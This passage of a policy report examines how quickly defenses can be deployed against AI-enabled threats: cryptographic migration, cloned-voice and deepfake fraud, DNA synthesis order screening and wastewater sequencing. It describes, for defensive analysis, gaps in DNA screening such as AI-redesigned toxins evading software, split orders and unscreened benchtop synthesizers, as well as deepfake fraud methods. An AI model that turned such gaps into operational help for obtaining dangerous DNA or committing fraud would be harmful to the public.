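| Task | If only 256-bit curves fail | If RSA and larger curves fail too |
|---|---|---|
| Protect new browser traffic to large sites | Mostly done already | Mostly done already |
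| Turn on new key agreement at other sites | Partly within 5 months | Partly within 5 months |
| Replace website certificates | Mostly within 5 months | More than 5 months |
| Replace roots and signature checks in old devices | Years | Years |
| Protect traffic recorded earlier | Impossible | Impossible |

The second row depends on thousands of separate site owners. Firefox's share reached 52% in 26 months, an average of two percentage points a month. Five more months at that pace would bring it only to 62%. A warning could speed this up, because common server software already supports the new method and many owners only have to enable it.

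The extent of the break matters most for certificates. In Xataka's test, 16 of the 40 sites signed with P-256. They could switch to RSA or P-384, which the NSA accepts as stopgaps, and many sites already renew their certificates automatically. Mozilla says most certificates higher up the chain already use stronger methods. If RSA failed too, websites would have to wait for post-quantum certificates and for browsers to accept them. Cloudflare (2026) has moved its deadline for a full transition from 2029 to 2027. Even if it finishes by the end of 2027, it will have taken about 13 months from the NSA's warning, longer than any of the three delay windows.

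Those windows may not apply well to a mathematical discovery. Open models catch up on hacking benchmarks in about five months, but finding a new attack on an elliptic curve may take more computing and more luck than any benchmark task. If the attack were expensive to run, ordinary criminals also couldn't afford it for some time after it became public. But an attacker who steals the method doesn't need a comparable model.

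Governments may be trying to lengthen the delay. *NSA bat OpenAI und Anthropic um Forschungspause* (Cornelißen, 2026) recounts reports in the New York Times and the Financial Times that, before issuing the warning, the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. Neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed this. A pause at two companies can't stop a foreign laboratory from looking for the same weakness, and the NSA's list had already given outsiders a plausible place to start. Secrecy also makes the defenders' work harder, because Mozilla, for example, has to decide which algorithms to drop first without knowing which one is weak.

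Soghoian worries that a rushed migration will take important systems offline, and Britain still recommends a measured approach for most users. But there is less reason for caution with key agreement, which browsers have used at scale for years, than with signatures. As an interim measure, the NSA recommends isolating and monitoring systems that nobody can upgrade quickly.

A more lasting solution is cryptographic agility, which means building systems so that their owners can switch algorithms without replacing the equipment. Hurst suggests that buyers ask a vendor to demonstrate how a device would change the algorithm it uses to check its own updates. If the change requires a new circuit board, the buyer can still choose another product. He also wants operators to practice such changes on live systems, since an untested switch may fail when it is needed. Agility does little for equipment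 already in use, and a device bought today without it may still be running in 20 years.

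## Stopping fraud by cloned voices and faked video

Organizations still have some time to replace their encryption, but the delay window for voice cloning closed in 2023. Since then, anyone has been able to copy a stranger's voice from a short recording, and defenders have had to catch up. A company or a family can adopt some of the best protections within days, but others require every bank or phone carrier in a country to change its systems. A few of these changes were well under way by 2023, but only because of older kinds of fraud.

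### When voice cloning became freely available

Rough tools for copying voices have circulated since about 2019, so any date for the first convincing ones is a judgment. In January 2023 the startup ElevenLabs opened a public service that could clone a voice from a short sample. That autumn another startup, Coqui, published the weights of XTTS, a model that needed only a few seconds of audio. This open model followed ElevenLabs's closed one by less than a year. The security company Recorded Future documented criminals selling voice cloning as a service as early as 2023, according to ITPro's *Deepfake voice calls are taking off, here’s what to do*.

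OpenAI also built a voice-cloning model, but said in March 2024 that it would not release it widely yet because it could be misused. Criminals already had other tools by then, so this restriction could hardly delay them.

Cloning has improved since. An attacker can now use a cloned voice on a live call and answer questions. Convincing video takes more effort, and it is less clear when it became freely available, but by early 2024 it was good enough to be used in a very large theft.

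### Measured losses

Official figures for AI-enabled fraud are much smaller than those for impersonation in general. In 2025 the FBI's complaint center received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of $893 million, according to its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Fake investments accounted for $632 million of the losses. Victims lost a little over $5 million to "distress" scams, in which a cloned voice imitates a relative in trouble.

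The table compares the AI-related losses with total losses for the same crimes. The totals come from a brochure by the complaint center, IC3. In business email compromise, a criminal poses as an executive or supplier to get a company to send money.

| Type of fraud, 2025 | All reported losses | Losses where the complaint mentioned AI | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | $8.6 billion | $632 million | 7% |
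| Business email compromise | $3 billion | $30 million | 1% |
| Technical support | $2.1 billion | $19 million | 1% |
| Romance and similar | $929 million | $19 million | 2% |
| Government impersonation | $798 million | $7 million | 1% |

The true shares are probably higher, because a victim who believes a fake has no reason to mention AI. But "AI-related" also covers text written by a chatbot, so the $893 million isn't limited to cloned voices and faked video. The Consumer Federation of America puts AI-enabled fraud at $6.3 billion, according to beSpacific's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026). That is about seven times the FBI's figure, and the federation's estimate for all online crime is higher than the FBI's by a similar factor. The federation therefore seems to have scaled up the FBI's figure to allow for unreported crime, rather than measured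 AI-enabled fraud separately.

Impersonation scams of all kinds cost far more. Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impostors in 2025, nearly 20% more than the year before, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026). Digital Watch's *US FTC reveals record losses from imposter scams in 2025* reports that business impostors took nearly $1 billion of that, mostly by posing as banks, and government impostors took about $920 million. Most of these scams may not have involved a cloned voice, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole sum to AI.

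### The Arup theft

In January 2024 a finance employee in the Hong Kong office of Arup, a British engineering company, received a message that seemed to come from the company's chief financial officer, asking for help with a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam, but then joined a video call where everyone else was a fake, made to look and sound like the financial officer and several colleagues. Hong Kong police believed the thieves had prepared the footage in advance from public recordings.

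The employee made 15 transfers totaling £20 million, or about $25 million, and discovered the fraud about a week after the first message by asking head office about the transaction. The employee had rightly been suspicious, but set the suspicion aside after seeing familiar faces. Most of the defenses below would not have required anyone to spot the fakes.

| Defense | Who has to act | Deployment time | Likely effect on the Arup theft |
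|---|---|---|---|
| Calling back on a known number | The company | Days | Exposes it before the first transfer |
| Approval by a second person | The company | Weeks | Stops it if that person checks independently |
| Hold on large payments to new accounts | The bank | Months | Leaves time to ask head office |
| Matching payee names to accounts | Every bank | 10 months for the largest UK banks, 5 years for the rest | Possible warning |
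| Authenticating callers' numbers | Every phone carrier | 18 months for large US carriers | None, because the thieves used a video call |
| Mandatory reimbursement | Lawmakers, a regulator and banks | 15 months in the UK | None, because Arup is too large to qualify |
| Provenance marks on media | Makers of cameras and software | Years, unfinished | None, unless the call software had required them |

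### Protections that take days or weeks

A call-back rule requires anyone who gets an unusual request for money to contact the supposed sender through a number already on file. The quality of the fake then doesn't matter, because the employee hangs up and calls that number. In 2024, an employee at the password company LastPass did something similar by reporting calls, texts and a voicemail from a fake chief executive, and the attack failed.

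Families can agree on a secret word to ask for when a relative calls in distress, as the FBI recommends. A secret word is safer than a question about the family, whose answer a criminal might find online. It also works when the cloned voice can reply in real time, although a frightened parent may forget to ask for it.

Requiring a second person to approve payments is useful only if that person contacts the source of the request separately. Criminals stole €95 million from Fideuram, an Italian private bank, of which authorities recovered about €53 million. The criminals sent the bank's chairman a WhatsApp message in the name of the parent company's chief executive, then followed it with a call in the cloned voice of a lawyer. The chairman told his finance department to arrange the transfers, according to Biometric Update's *Italian bank loses $108M to AI messaging fraud*. Several people may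 therefore have handled the payments, but they were acting on the word of a chairman who had been deceived.

It is hard to tell how many companies follow such rules. In a 2026 survey by Pindrop, which sells deepfake detection, just 10% of security leaders said their organizations had defenses built specifically against deepfakes (Help Net Security, *Deepfakes become a board priority once an executive falls for one*, 2026). The other 90% may include companies with strict call-back rules, which respondents might not have counted as such defenses. Official loss figures don't separate companies with call-back rules from those without, so they can't show how much money the rules save.

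### Protections that take months

A payment hold gives the victim time to reconsider or check with someone. Since October 2024, UK law has let banks delay a payment by up to 72 hours more than usual if they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud. A bank needs staff to contact customers and rules for choosing which payments to hold, but it doesn't need other banks to cooperate.

Bank staff can also intervene in person. Under Britain's Banking Protocol, branch staff call the police when they suspect that a customer is being defrauded. The scheme kept £58.8 million from criminals in 2025, according to the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* from UK Finance, the industry's trade association. That is about a tenth of what British customers lost that year through transfers they were tricked into making. However, the scheme depends on customers coming to a branch, and most payments now happen online.

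Banks can also stop using a customer's voice as a password. In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox got into his own account at Lloyds Bank with a synthetic copy of his voice, and a year later OpenAI urged banks to phase out voice authentication. A bank that already confirms logins through its app could make the change within months.

British losses from telephone banking fraud don't yet suggest an emergency. They fell 53% in 2025 to £7.9 million, the lowest figure on record, partly because customers use telephone banking less than before. UK Finance still calls voice recognition software effective against this fraud. A bank might reasonably keep using voice recognition, but Cox's experiment is a good reason not to rely on it alone.

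### Protections that take years

**Payee names.** British banks used to send payments by account number and ignore the payee's name that the customer typed. In August 2019 the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) ordered the six largest banking groups to compare that name with the one on the account. Most did so by mid-2020, but the last deadline for smaller firms was October 2024. In February 2026 the PSR fined Bank of Ireland UK for missing its deadline.

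The European Union passed a similar requirement in March 2024. It took effect in the eurozone in October 2025, and banks elsewhere in the EU have until 2027 to comply.

A name check warns a customer who thinks he is paying his lawyer but has been given a criminal's account number. It might not have helped at Arup, since an employee who believes a transaction is secret may expect to pay a stranger. The check finds a match if the thieves supply the account holder's real name.

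**Caller authentication.** In December 2019 Congress passed a law requiring phone carriers to sign calls digitally, so the receiving carrier can check whether the displayed number is genuine. Large carriers had to comply by June 2021. Smaller ones got extensions, and older networks that don't use internet technology can't pass the standard signature along. Even full coverage would authenticate only the number, so a criminal could still use a cloned voice on his own phone line.

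Nobody has cleanly measured the law's effect on losses, but the trend is discouraging. Reports of government impostors rose 40% in 2025. Part of the increase came from text messages demanding unpaid road tolls, and the signatures on calls don't apply to texts.

**Mandatory reimbursement.** In 2016, the consumer group Which? formally complained that British banks left victims of transfer scams to bear the loss. Parliament gave the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR) the power to require reimbursement in June 2023. Since October 7, 2024, banks have had to repay most victims, which gives the banks a financial reason to stop the fraud. In the first 18 months, they repaid £316 million, or 88% of the money lost to scams within the rule's scope (PSR, 2026).

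Frontier Economics' *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, an evaluation that the PSR commissioned, estimates that losses over Faster Payments, the UK's main system for instant transfers, fell by about 21%, or £73 million a year. The number of scams fell by nearly 35,000, and the PSR says the firms with the most fraud beforehand improved the most. This is the best measurement of any of these defenses, although banks also had other reasons to tighten their controls, as Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) acknowledges.

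UK Finance's own figures show that losses from transfer scams rose 19% in 2025, but they aren't directly comparable with Frontier's. UK Finance says it dates a fraud by when the bank closed the claim, while Frontier used the date of the payment, so UK Finance's total includes older scams, some from before the rule. It also includes payments that the rule doesn't cover, such as transfers abroad.

Critics of reimbursement worry that customers will become careless if they know they'll get their money back. Banks rejected only 3% of claims for lack of care by the customer, and the PSR sees no sign of people becoming significantly less cautious. The rejection rate is indirect evidence, since a customer can be somewhat careless and still qualify.

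The rule protects individuals, very small businesses and small charities, up to £85,000 per claim. The PSR planned to begin consulting on its scam policies in December 2026, according to its roadmap (PSR, 2026).

**Australia's scam law.** Banks complain that they pay for frauds that begin elsewhere. In UK Finance's data, 66% of transfer scams start online and another 17% through phone companies. In response to this problem, Australia passed a law in February 2025 that gives banks, phone companies and online platforms duties to prevent and disrupt scams, with fines that can exceed A$50 million. The law did not protect anyone when it passed, because the government first has to designate each industry and write detailed rules for it. It is too early to measure an effect on losses.

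**Provenance marks.** Since 2021, a group of companies including Adobe and Microsoft has developed a way for cameras and editing software to attach a signed record of a file's origin. Criminals can use tools that don't attach one. Viewers can therefore infer very little from a missing mark until almost all genuine recordings carry one, which could take many years because people keep their old phones and cameras. No measurement shows that these marks have reduced fraud losses.

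### How well people and software recognize fakes

People are poor at recognizing fakes. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) combined the results of 56 papers and found an overall accuracy of about 56%, which was not reliably better than guessing. Accuracy was about 57% for video and 62% for audio, with wide margins of error. Participants in such experiments usually know that some of the material may be fake. An employee on a routine call has no such warning and would probably do worse.

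Deepfake detectors often do well on the kinds of fakes they were trained on and much worse on new ones. Deepfake-Eval-2024, a test published in 2025, uses fakes that circulated on social media in 2024. *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that open-source detectors lost roughly half their AUC on this test. AUC is the probability that a detector rates a random fake as more suspicious than a random genuine recording. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5, so a detector that loses half of a near-perfect score is close to guessing. Commercial systems did better, but none reached 90% accuracy.

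The same paper cites a test in which leading detectors performed close to chance on images that had fooled people. In another test, by the identity-checking company Sumsub, simple changes to quality defeated most open-source detectors. This matters for fraud because phone lines and video calls degrade quality anyway. The paper proposes a detector that its operators keep updating, which is a reason to emphasize the weaknesses of existing ones, but the results come from several independent tests.

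Even 90% accuracy would not be enough to block calls automatically. Suppose a bank receives 100,000 genuine calls and 10 fake ones. A detector that is right 90% of the time on both would catch nine of the fakes, but would also flag 10,000 genuine calls. The bank could still use its warnings to decide which callers to check in another way, but much of the protection would then come from the second check.

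### Checking the payment instead of the recording

Defenses that check the payment or the identity should last longer than those that check the recording. A call-back or a payee-name check works equally well however good the fake is, but a detector has to improve whenever the fakes do. British statistics provide a rough test of this claim, because the largest banks began checking payee names in 2020 and voice cloning became freely available in 2023.

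UK Finance divides transfer scams into two groups. In one, a criminal poses as someone the victim trusts, such as a bank, an employer or a supplier, and redirects the money. In the other, the money goes to the person the victim meant to pay, but the investment, purchase or romance is fake. The table shows the total losses for each group.

| Year | Redirected payments | Payments to dishonest recipients |
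|---|---|---|
| 2020 | £220 million | £201 million |
| 2021 | £284 million | £299 million |
| 2022 | £241 million | £245 million |
| 2023 | £198 million | £262 million |
| 2024 | £160 million | £324 million |
| 2025 | £139 million | £437 million |

Losses from redirected payments have halved since 2021, even though imitating a trusted person has become far easier. Losses from fraud in the name of a chief executive, the type closest to the Arup case, fell from £13.4 million in 2022 to £5.6 million in 2025. UK Finance credits investment in fraud prevention and customer education, and says that name checks and payment warnings can help banks catch redirected payments. It represents the banks that paid for these measures, so it has an interest in crediting them, but the steady fall suggests that cloned voices have not overwhelmed the banks' defenses.

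However, a single large theft can greatly change the figures for executive fraud. One British loss the size of Arup's would be more than three times the 2025 total.

The other half of the table is the best evidence against relying on payment checks. Losses to dishonest recipients have more than doubled since 2020, and in 2025 they rose by more than losses from redirected payments fell. An investor who believes in a fake fund will probably ignore a bank's warning, and the payee's name may match perfectly. AI can help these fraudsters too. The FBI describes investment clubs that use AI-generated videos and voices of celebrities, which victims can't check with a call-back because they have never had the celebrity's number.

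Criminals may also be moving to payments that the reimbursement rule leaves out. Which? points to sharp increases in transfers abroad and between accounts at the same bank. Losses on international transfers rose from £25.9 million in 2023 to £69.6 million in 2025. The rule can't explain all of this increase, because it began only in October 2024 and more than half of the increase came in 2024. But losses rose by another £20 million in 2025, so at least some of the £73 million that Frontier measured may have moved instead of disappearing.

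The claim therefore holds for fraud in which criminals pose as a trusted person. Payment checks have kept working against this kind of fraud, but they have not stopped total losses from rising. Some identity checks are also less durable than they appear. A bank that asks a new customer for a selfie is checking a recording, which can be faked. The companies BioCatch and Nasdaq Verafin warn in UK Finance's report that criminals already use deepfakes to open accounts.

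One-time passcodes don't depend on how the customer looks or sounds, but criminals get around them by persuading customers to reveal the code. Even so, UK Finance says that passcodes and similar checks have reduced the average loss per case. The average for card fraud fell from £410 in 2015 to £158 in 2025, although the number of cases reached a record high.

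## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Companies that make DNA can check an order before they ship it, much as British banks reduced some kinds of fraud by checking payments before sending the money. Biologists routinely send these companies a sequence, the string of chemical letters (bases) they want, and receive the DNA within days. Nearly all of them want it for legitimate research, but someone with enough skill could use purchased DNA to build a dangerous virus.

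The checks rely on software, which can improve quickly. In 2023, researchers found that AI-redesigned proteins could get past it, and they distributed a fix after about ten months of work. Governments have been much slower to require companies to use the software. The United States drafted voluntary guidance in 2009, and its first policy with outside testing and real penalties won't fully apply until October 2027.

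### How a company checks an order

The company's software compares the order with a database of sequences from known pathogens and toxins. It checks both the DNA and the protein it would encode, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology*, a 2026 review. If a match is close enough, an employee investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use, then decides whether to make the DNA. Gammack, in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, describes this process from experience as an executive at a synthesis company. Many matches are innocent, because people who develop vaccines also need genes from dangerous viruses.

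Building the database is hard because governments list dangerous organisms and toxins without specifying which sequences matter, as Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* explains. Companies therefore screen against different databases. An industry group, the Sequence Biosecurity Risk Consortium, has sorted more than 1.1 million sequences by risk, and regulators could adopt its work.

Several free programs can compare sequences, so most of the cost comes from checking customers. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), a strategy from the think tank IFP, cites a study in which a human reviewer cost $14.04 per customer and an AI-assisted check, which was at least as accurate, cost $1.18. A gene-length order typically costs $70 to $210, so the human check would add 7% to 20% to the cost of a new customer's first order, and the AI-assisted one less than 2%. The staff of Sentinel Bio, a charity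 that funds work on screening, wrote the strategy, so they have a stake in showing that screening is affordable.

These checks rarely catch anyone. Twist Bioscience, a major provider, referred fewer than five orders to law enforcement in ten years, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*. James Diggans, the company's head of biosecurity, thinks the number of people trying to misuse synthetic DNA "may be very close to zero." IFP knows of no case in which anyone has used it to build a bioweapon. But this record comes from a period when such an attack required rare skills, so it is less reassuring about a future in which AI supplies some of them. The rarity of misuse also helps explain why some companies don't screen. They would bear the cost and lose some orders, while almost all the benefit would go to other people.

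### How many companies screen

EBRC's *Security Screening in Synthetic DNA Synthesis* (2022) recounts that in 2006 a reporter for *The Guardian* ordered a segment of smallpox DNA and had it delivered to a London apartment. In 2025 the Sentinel Bio team had a short fragment of the Ebola genome shipped to a shared office, and nobody asked any questions. Neither fragment was dangerous by itself, but after almost two decades of voluntary screening, at least one company would still ship such a fragment.

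The share of companies that screen is uncertain, partly because researchers keep it secret. IFP describes studies from 2023 and 2024 in which testers tried to obtain hazardous sequences. The studies confirmed that screening was inadequate across the industry, but the researchers withheld the results so that attackers couldn't learn which companies to use. According to IFP, about 200 companies sell gene-length DNA, with 25% of them in the United States, 33% in China and 11% in the European Union. Large providers tend to screen, so the share of orders screened is probably higher than the share of companies that screen. The share of companies matters more, however, because an attacker can choose a small one.

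IFP wants more than 80% of companies to screen by 2030. A simplified version of its model shows why partial coverage is of limited use. Let c be the share of companies that screen and e the chance that a screening company catches a dangerous order. A buyer who picks a company at random gets through on the first try with probability 1 − ce. If a refusal has no consequences, he can keep trying until he succeeds. So let r be the chance that a refusal ends his attempts, because the police find him or he gives up. His overall chance of success is then

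(1 − ce) / (1 − ce(1 − r))

For illustration, the table assumes that screening catches 90% of dangerous orders and that half of all refusals end the attempt. Each of the first three rows also assumes that nobody outside the named places screens.

| Where every company screens | Share of companies | Buyer's eventual chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25% | 87% |
| United States and EU | 36% | 81% |
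| United States, EU and China | 69% | 55% |
| IFP's target | 80% | 44% |
| Everywhere | 100% | 18% |

Voluntary screening elsewhere would improve the results in the first three rows. IFP's full model also accounts for people who don't place an order because they are too worried about getting caught. In that model, raising screening coverage from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, but the benefit grows quickly once coverage passes 50% to 60%.

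All of this assumes that the buyer can't tell which companies screen. If he can, he orders from one that doesn't, and screening by the other 80% makes no difference. IFP compares screening to LoJack, a hidden tracking device for cars. Car theft fell sharply in US cities that introduced it, though fewer than 2% of cars had it. The comparison is too favorable to screening, because a professional thief steals many cars and will eventually take one with a tracker, while an attacker might need only a few orders.

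### Split orders, benchtop machines and old lists

Even a company that screens well sees only its own orders. Someone could divide a dangerous sequence among several suppliers so that none of them receives enough to recognize it. A shared clearinghouse could compare orders across companies, but work on one has only begun. It would also need many more companies to take part than today's screening does, since up to five times as many companies make short fragments as make whole genes. Monrad and colleagues write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Sentinel Bio, 2026) that recent technical advances have made gene-length screening insufficient on its own.

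A benchtop synthesizer prints DNA in the customer's own laboratory, so the customer doesn't need a supplier. Few laboratories have one, and most of these machines can't make very long sequences, but both are changing. Manufacturers can build screening into a new machine, even one that is never connected to the internet. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* describes free software, SecureDNA, that works with such machines. *Securing Benchtop DNA Synthesizers* (Langenkamp, 2025) recommends checking every buyer's identity and having a biosafety authority approve anyone who wants to print a sequence of concern. Adding screening to thousands of machines already in use would be much harder. Yet Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full-time on securing benchtop synthesizers.

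The lists are also becoming outdated. Rules and proposals in Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the EU still center on sequences from known pathogens, according to *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era*. A list can't include a harmful protein that nobody has seen before. *Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) argues for software that predicts what a sequence does, starting with toxins because they are the easiest to predict.

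### The Microsoft study

In October 2023, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann tested whether AI could already be used to get around the lists. They used openly available protein-design software to create new versions of a known toxin on a computer. They then sent the sequences to four synthesis companies, and nearly all of the sequences passed the screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper.

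The researchers kept the weakness confidential and invited synthesis companies and makers of screening software to help fix it. In their larger study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, *Science*, October 2025), they generated more than 75,000 variants of hazardous proteins and ran them through four screening tools. They also included redesigned harmless proteins, so that a tool couldn't do well by flagging everything.

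At first, not all the tools could detect the variants reliably. After the repairs, they caught an average of 97% of the variants that computer predictions rated most likely to work, according to the preprint *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*. This figure isn't directly comparable with the result of the first test, because that test covered a single toxin and didn't count only the variants rated most likely to work.

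Nobody made any of the hazardous proteins, so the study doesn't show how many would have been harmful. In a later laboratory experiment, harmless proteins redesigned in a similar way didn't reliably keep their function. The original weakness may therefore have been less dangerous than the number of undetected sequences suggests.

Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* says the team developed and distributed the repair over ten months, which just fits within the longest of the three delay windows estimated earlier. But restricting an AI model would not have provided those ten months, because the design software was already public. If there were any attackers, they were delayed because the researchers kept quiet about the weakness until vendors had repaired it. The researchers still restrict access to the most sensitive data through a nonprofit that decides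 who has a legitimate need for it.

The repair has held up fairly well. Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested four repaired tools on short pieces of redesigned sequences in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*. Two worked reliably on pieces of only 50 bases. Of the other two, one missed too many dangerous pieces and one flagged too many harmless ones, but their updated versions did better. Several of the researchers work for companies that sell screening tools or DNA, so an independent test would be more convincing.

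According to the same study, the tools still depend on some resemblance to known proteins, so they would fail if AI could design working proteins with almost no such resemblance. Current design software seems largely unable to do this. Tools that predict function directly aren't ready for use yet, and the researchers don't know whether a 50-base piece contains enough information for such a prediction. Arturo Casadevall, a microbiologist at Johns Hopkins University, told WBHM that he is concerned about the weaknesses nobody has found yet.

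A software repair also protects only the companies that use the software. An attacker who can find a company that doesn't screen doesn't need AI-redesigned proteins. IFP therefore considers getting more companies to screen more urgent than improving detection.

### From voluntary guidance to a condition of funding

In 2009, five large DNA providers made the first organized response to the smallpox order by founding the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreeing on a common screening protocol. That November, the US Department of Health and Human Services published a draft of its *Screening Framework Guidance for Synthetic Double-Stranded DNA Providers* (2009), which it finalized in 2010.

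The guidance was voluntary, and at least one scientist doubted that anyone had tested its screening method. According to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*, he recruited undergraduates to test the draft version, and they published their findings in 2011. The department didn't issue broader guidance until 2023.

| Date | US government action | Who had to comply |
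|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Guidance for DNA providers | Nobody |
| October 2023 | Guidance extended to customers and benchtop makers | Nobody |
| 2024 | White House framework | Federally funded buyers, from April 2025 |
| May 2025 | Executive order to revise or replace the framework | Nobody new |
| November 2026 | New national policy | Federally funded buyers, fully from October 2027 |

Under the 2024 framework, federally funded researchers were supposed to buy only from companies that screen orders. This led some companies to adopt screening, but they could choose their own software and certify their own compliance. Outside researchers later ran tests and found that some companies that claimed to screen didn't do it well enough.

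Funded researchers were due to start complying with the framework on April 26, 2025. In May, President Trump ordered the White House science office to revise or replace it. The replacement came 15 months after the order's deadline. In the meantime, companies had reason to be confused about the old rules. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* described the framework as already abolished, while Ram (2026), in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook*, told companies to expect a stricter standard under it on October 13, 2026. The government had promised guidance on how to meet that standard but hadn't issued it by early October.

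On November 5, 2026, the White House published the replacement. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out its main requirements. Federally funded life scientists may buy synthetic DNA, synthetic RNA and benchtop synthesizers only from certified suppliers. Suppliers must check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. They must also run every order of 50 bases or more through software that the standards agency NIST has verified. New benchtop synthesizers must run only jobs that verified software has authorized, with limited exceptions for offline use.

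The policy is much stronger than self-certification. NIST will test suppliers by trying to get dangerous orders past them. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and become ineligible for up to five years. The violation can also count against the researcher's whole institution.

The policy's weaknesses are mostly in who it covers. Private laboratories, companies and individuals can still buy from anyone. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays *Science*'s interviews with three biosecurity experts who support the policy but see gaps. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins notes that it applies only in the United States and doesn't cover benchtop DNA synthesizers already in use. Manufacturers may offer to buy these back, but don't have to. Drew Endy of Stanford worries that NIST has a lot to do in a short time without assured funding.

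The policy may also make it easier to tell which companies don't screen. Funded researchers have to know which suppliers are certified, and others could probably find out too. For this reason, IFP warned against public lists of companies that screen. A law that covered every supplier in the country would avoid the problem.

### Who is legally required to screen

At the end of 2026, no country appears to have a general law in force that requires DNA companies to screen their orders. The new US policy comes closest, but it works through conditions on research money and is still being phased in, and a later president can change it without Congress.

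Two bipartisan bills in Congress would go further. S. 3741, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026, would direct the Department of Commerce to require screening of both orders and customers (Mondaq, *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). The House bill, H.R. 10197, is narrower. California's Assembly Bill 1864 would impose similar requirements within that state. In June the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter in favor of mandatory screening, and large US synthesis companies also support legislation.

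Industries rarely ask for regulation, but companies that screen have a commercial reason to want it. Gammack complains that they lose orders to competitors that don't screen. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) lists gridlock in Congress and regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules to suit itself, among the remaining obstacles.

Other governments are at earlier stages. Britain issued screening guidance in 2024 (Peresson, 2025, *Taking Stock of the biosecurity landscape*) and made mandatory screening a priority in 2025. The EU's proposed Biotech Act includes screening, although most of the act aims to reduce regulation. New Zealand has introduced a bill.

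The British case for mandatory screening relies on an estimate by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and RAND Europe that every £1 spent would save society £3.50 by preventing pandemics. They put the net benefit at £150 million a year over 20 years, which implies costs of about £60 million a year. The benefit depends on how likely a deliberate pandemic is and how often screening would prevent one, and nobody can measure either with much confidence.

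Screening requirements in one country can influence companies in another. IFP spoke to a German supplier that adopted better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for US research grants. Hopkins suggests that if the US requires screening for market access, companies in other countries may screen for economic reasons, without a diplomatic agreement. This incentive is strong for a company with many American customers but weak for one that sells mainly within China. ChinaTalk suggests adding screening to the agenda of US-Chinese talks on AI, since it would cost both countries little and wouldn't slow their AI development.

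### What a government could finish in 6 and 18 months

Within a single country, law is the slowest part of deploying screening. The software exists, and its makers repaired a serious weakness in ten months. The United States will have taken 29 months to go from the 2025 executive order to full enforcement, and only for federally funded buyers. Officials spent 18 of those months producing the policy, and suppliers and laboratories have the other 11 to comply. International coverage takes longer still. Even if every company in the United States and the EU screened its orders, about two-thirds of the world's suppliers of gene-length DNA would remain outside US and EU rules.

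Within six months, a government that had already decided to act could fund free screening tools and AI-assisted customer checks. It could adopt the industry's existing list of sequences as a provisional standard and have its own laboratories buy only from companies that screen. It could distribute a software fix that was nearly finished. These measures would help during a five-month delay if work started slightly before the delay began, but they would not apply to most private buyers.

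Eighteen months would be enough for something like the new US policy if officials wrote it in about 7 months instead of 18. A law covering every supplier would be hard to finish in that time. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends giving the Department of Commerce a year after enactment to write binding rules, so Congress would have to pass the law within six months, and suppliers would still need time to comply. New benchtop machines could have built-in screening by then if manufacturers started at once, but many older ones would probably remain in use.

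Screening across most of the world will take longer. Monrad and colleagues still hope to reach 80% of companies by 2030, but they admit advances in AI and biology could make screening less reliable than they once hoped. Sentinel Bio says that if this happens, it would be prepared to work on other defenses instead. Gronvall already wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would also help against a natural pandemic.

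## Detecting new pathogens by sequencing wastewater and travelers' samples

Screening DNA orders won't stop every determined buyer, and it doesn't prevent natural outbreaks. If a new virus starts spreading, health officials can limit the damage most easily while few people have it. Laboratories can now look for such a virus by sequencing the genetic material in sewage or travelers' swabs, without knowing in advance what they will find. The main US network that does this covers only about 4% of the population. A national system would probably take two to three years to build once funded, and officials have no standard procedure for responding to an alarm.

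### Reading all the genetic material in a sample

Most wastewater programs use PCR, a test that looks for short stretches of genetic material from a virus chosen in advance. PCR is sensitive and precise, but it can't find a virus it wasn't designed to detect, and it can miss a familiar virus that has mutated. Wastewater tests missed a measles case that Wisconsin recorded in February 2026, although its strain had caused about 5% to 10% of US cases in 2025, according to EIN Presswire's *CDC report notes challenges of using wastewater detection for measles, other viruses*. Officials have since released a better procedure for that strain. But SecureBio's *Metagenomics* notes, based on experience with COVID tests, that the next mutation may defeat a redesigned test too.

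Metagenomic sequencing can detect pathogens without a laboratory choosing in advance which ones to look for. The laboratory breaks all the DNA and RNA in a sample into short fragments, and a machine reads the letters of each one. Software then compares these "reads" with databases of known organisms. It can identify a new virus by its partial resemblance to a known one and flag reads that join sequences from different organisms, which is a possible sign of genetic engineering.

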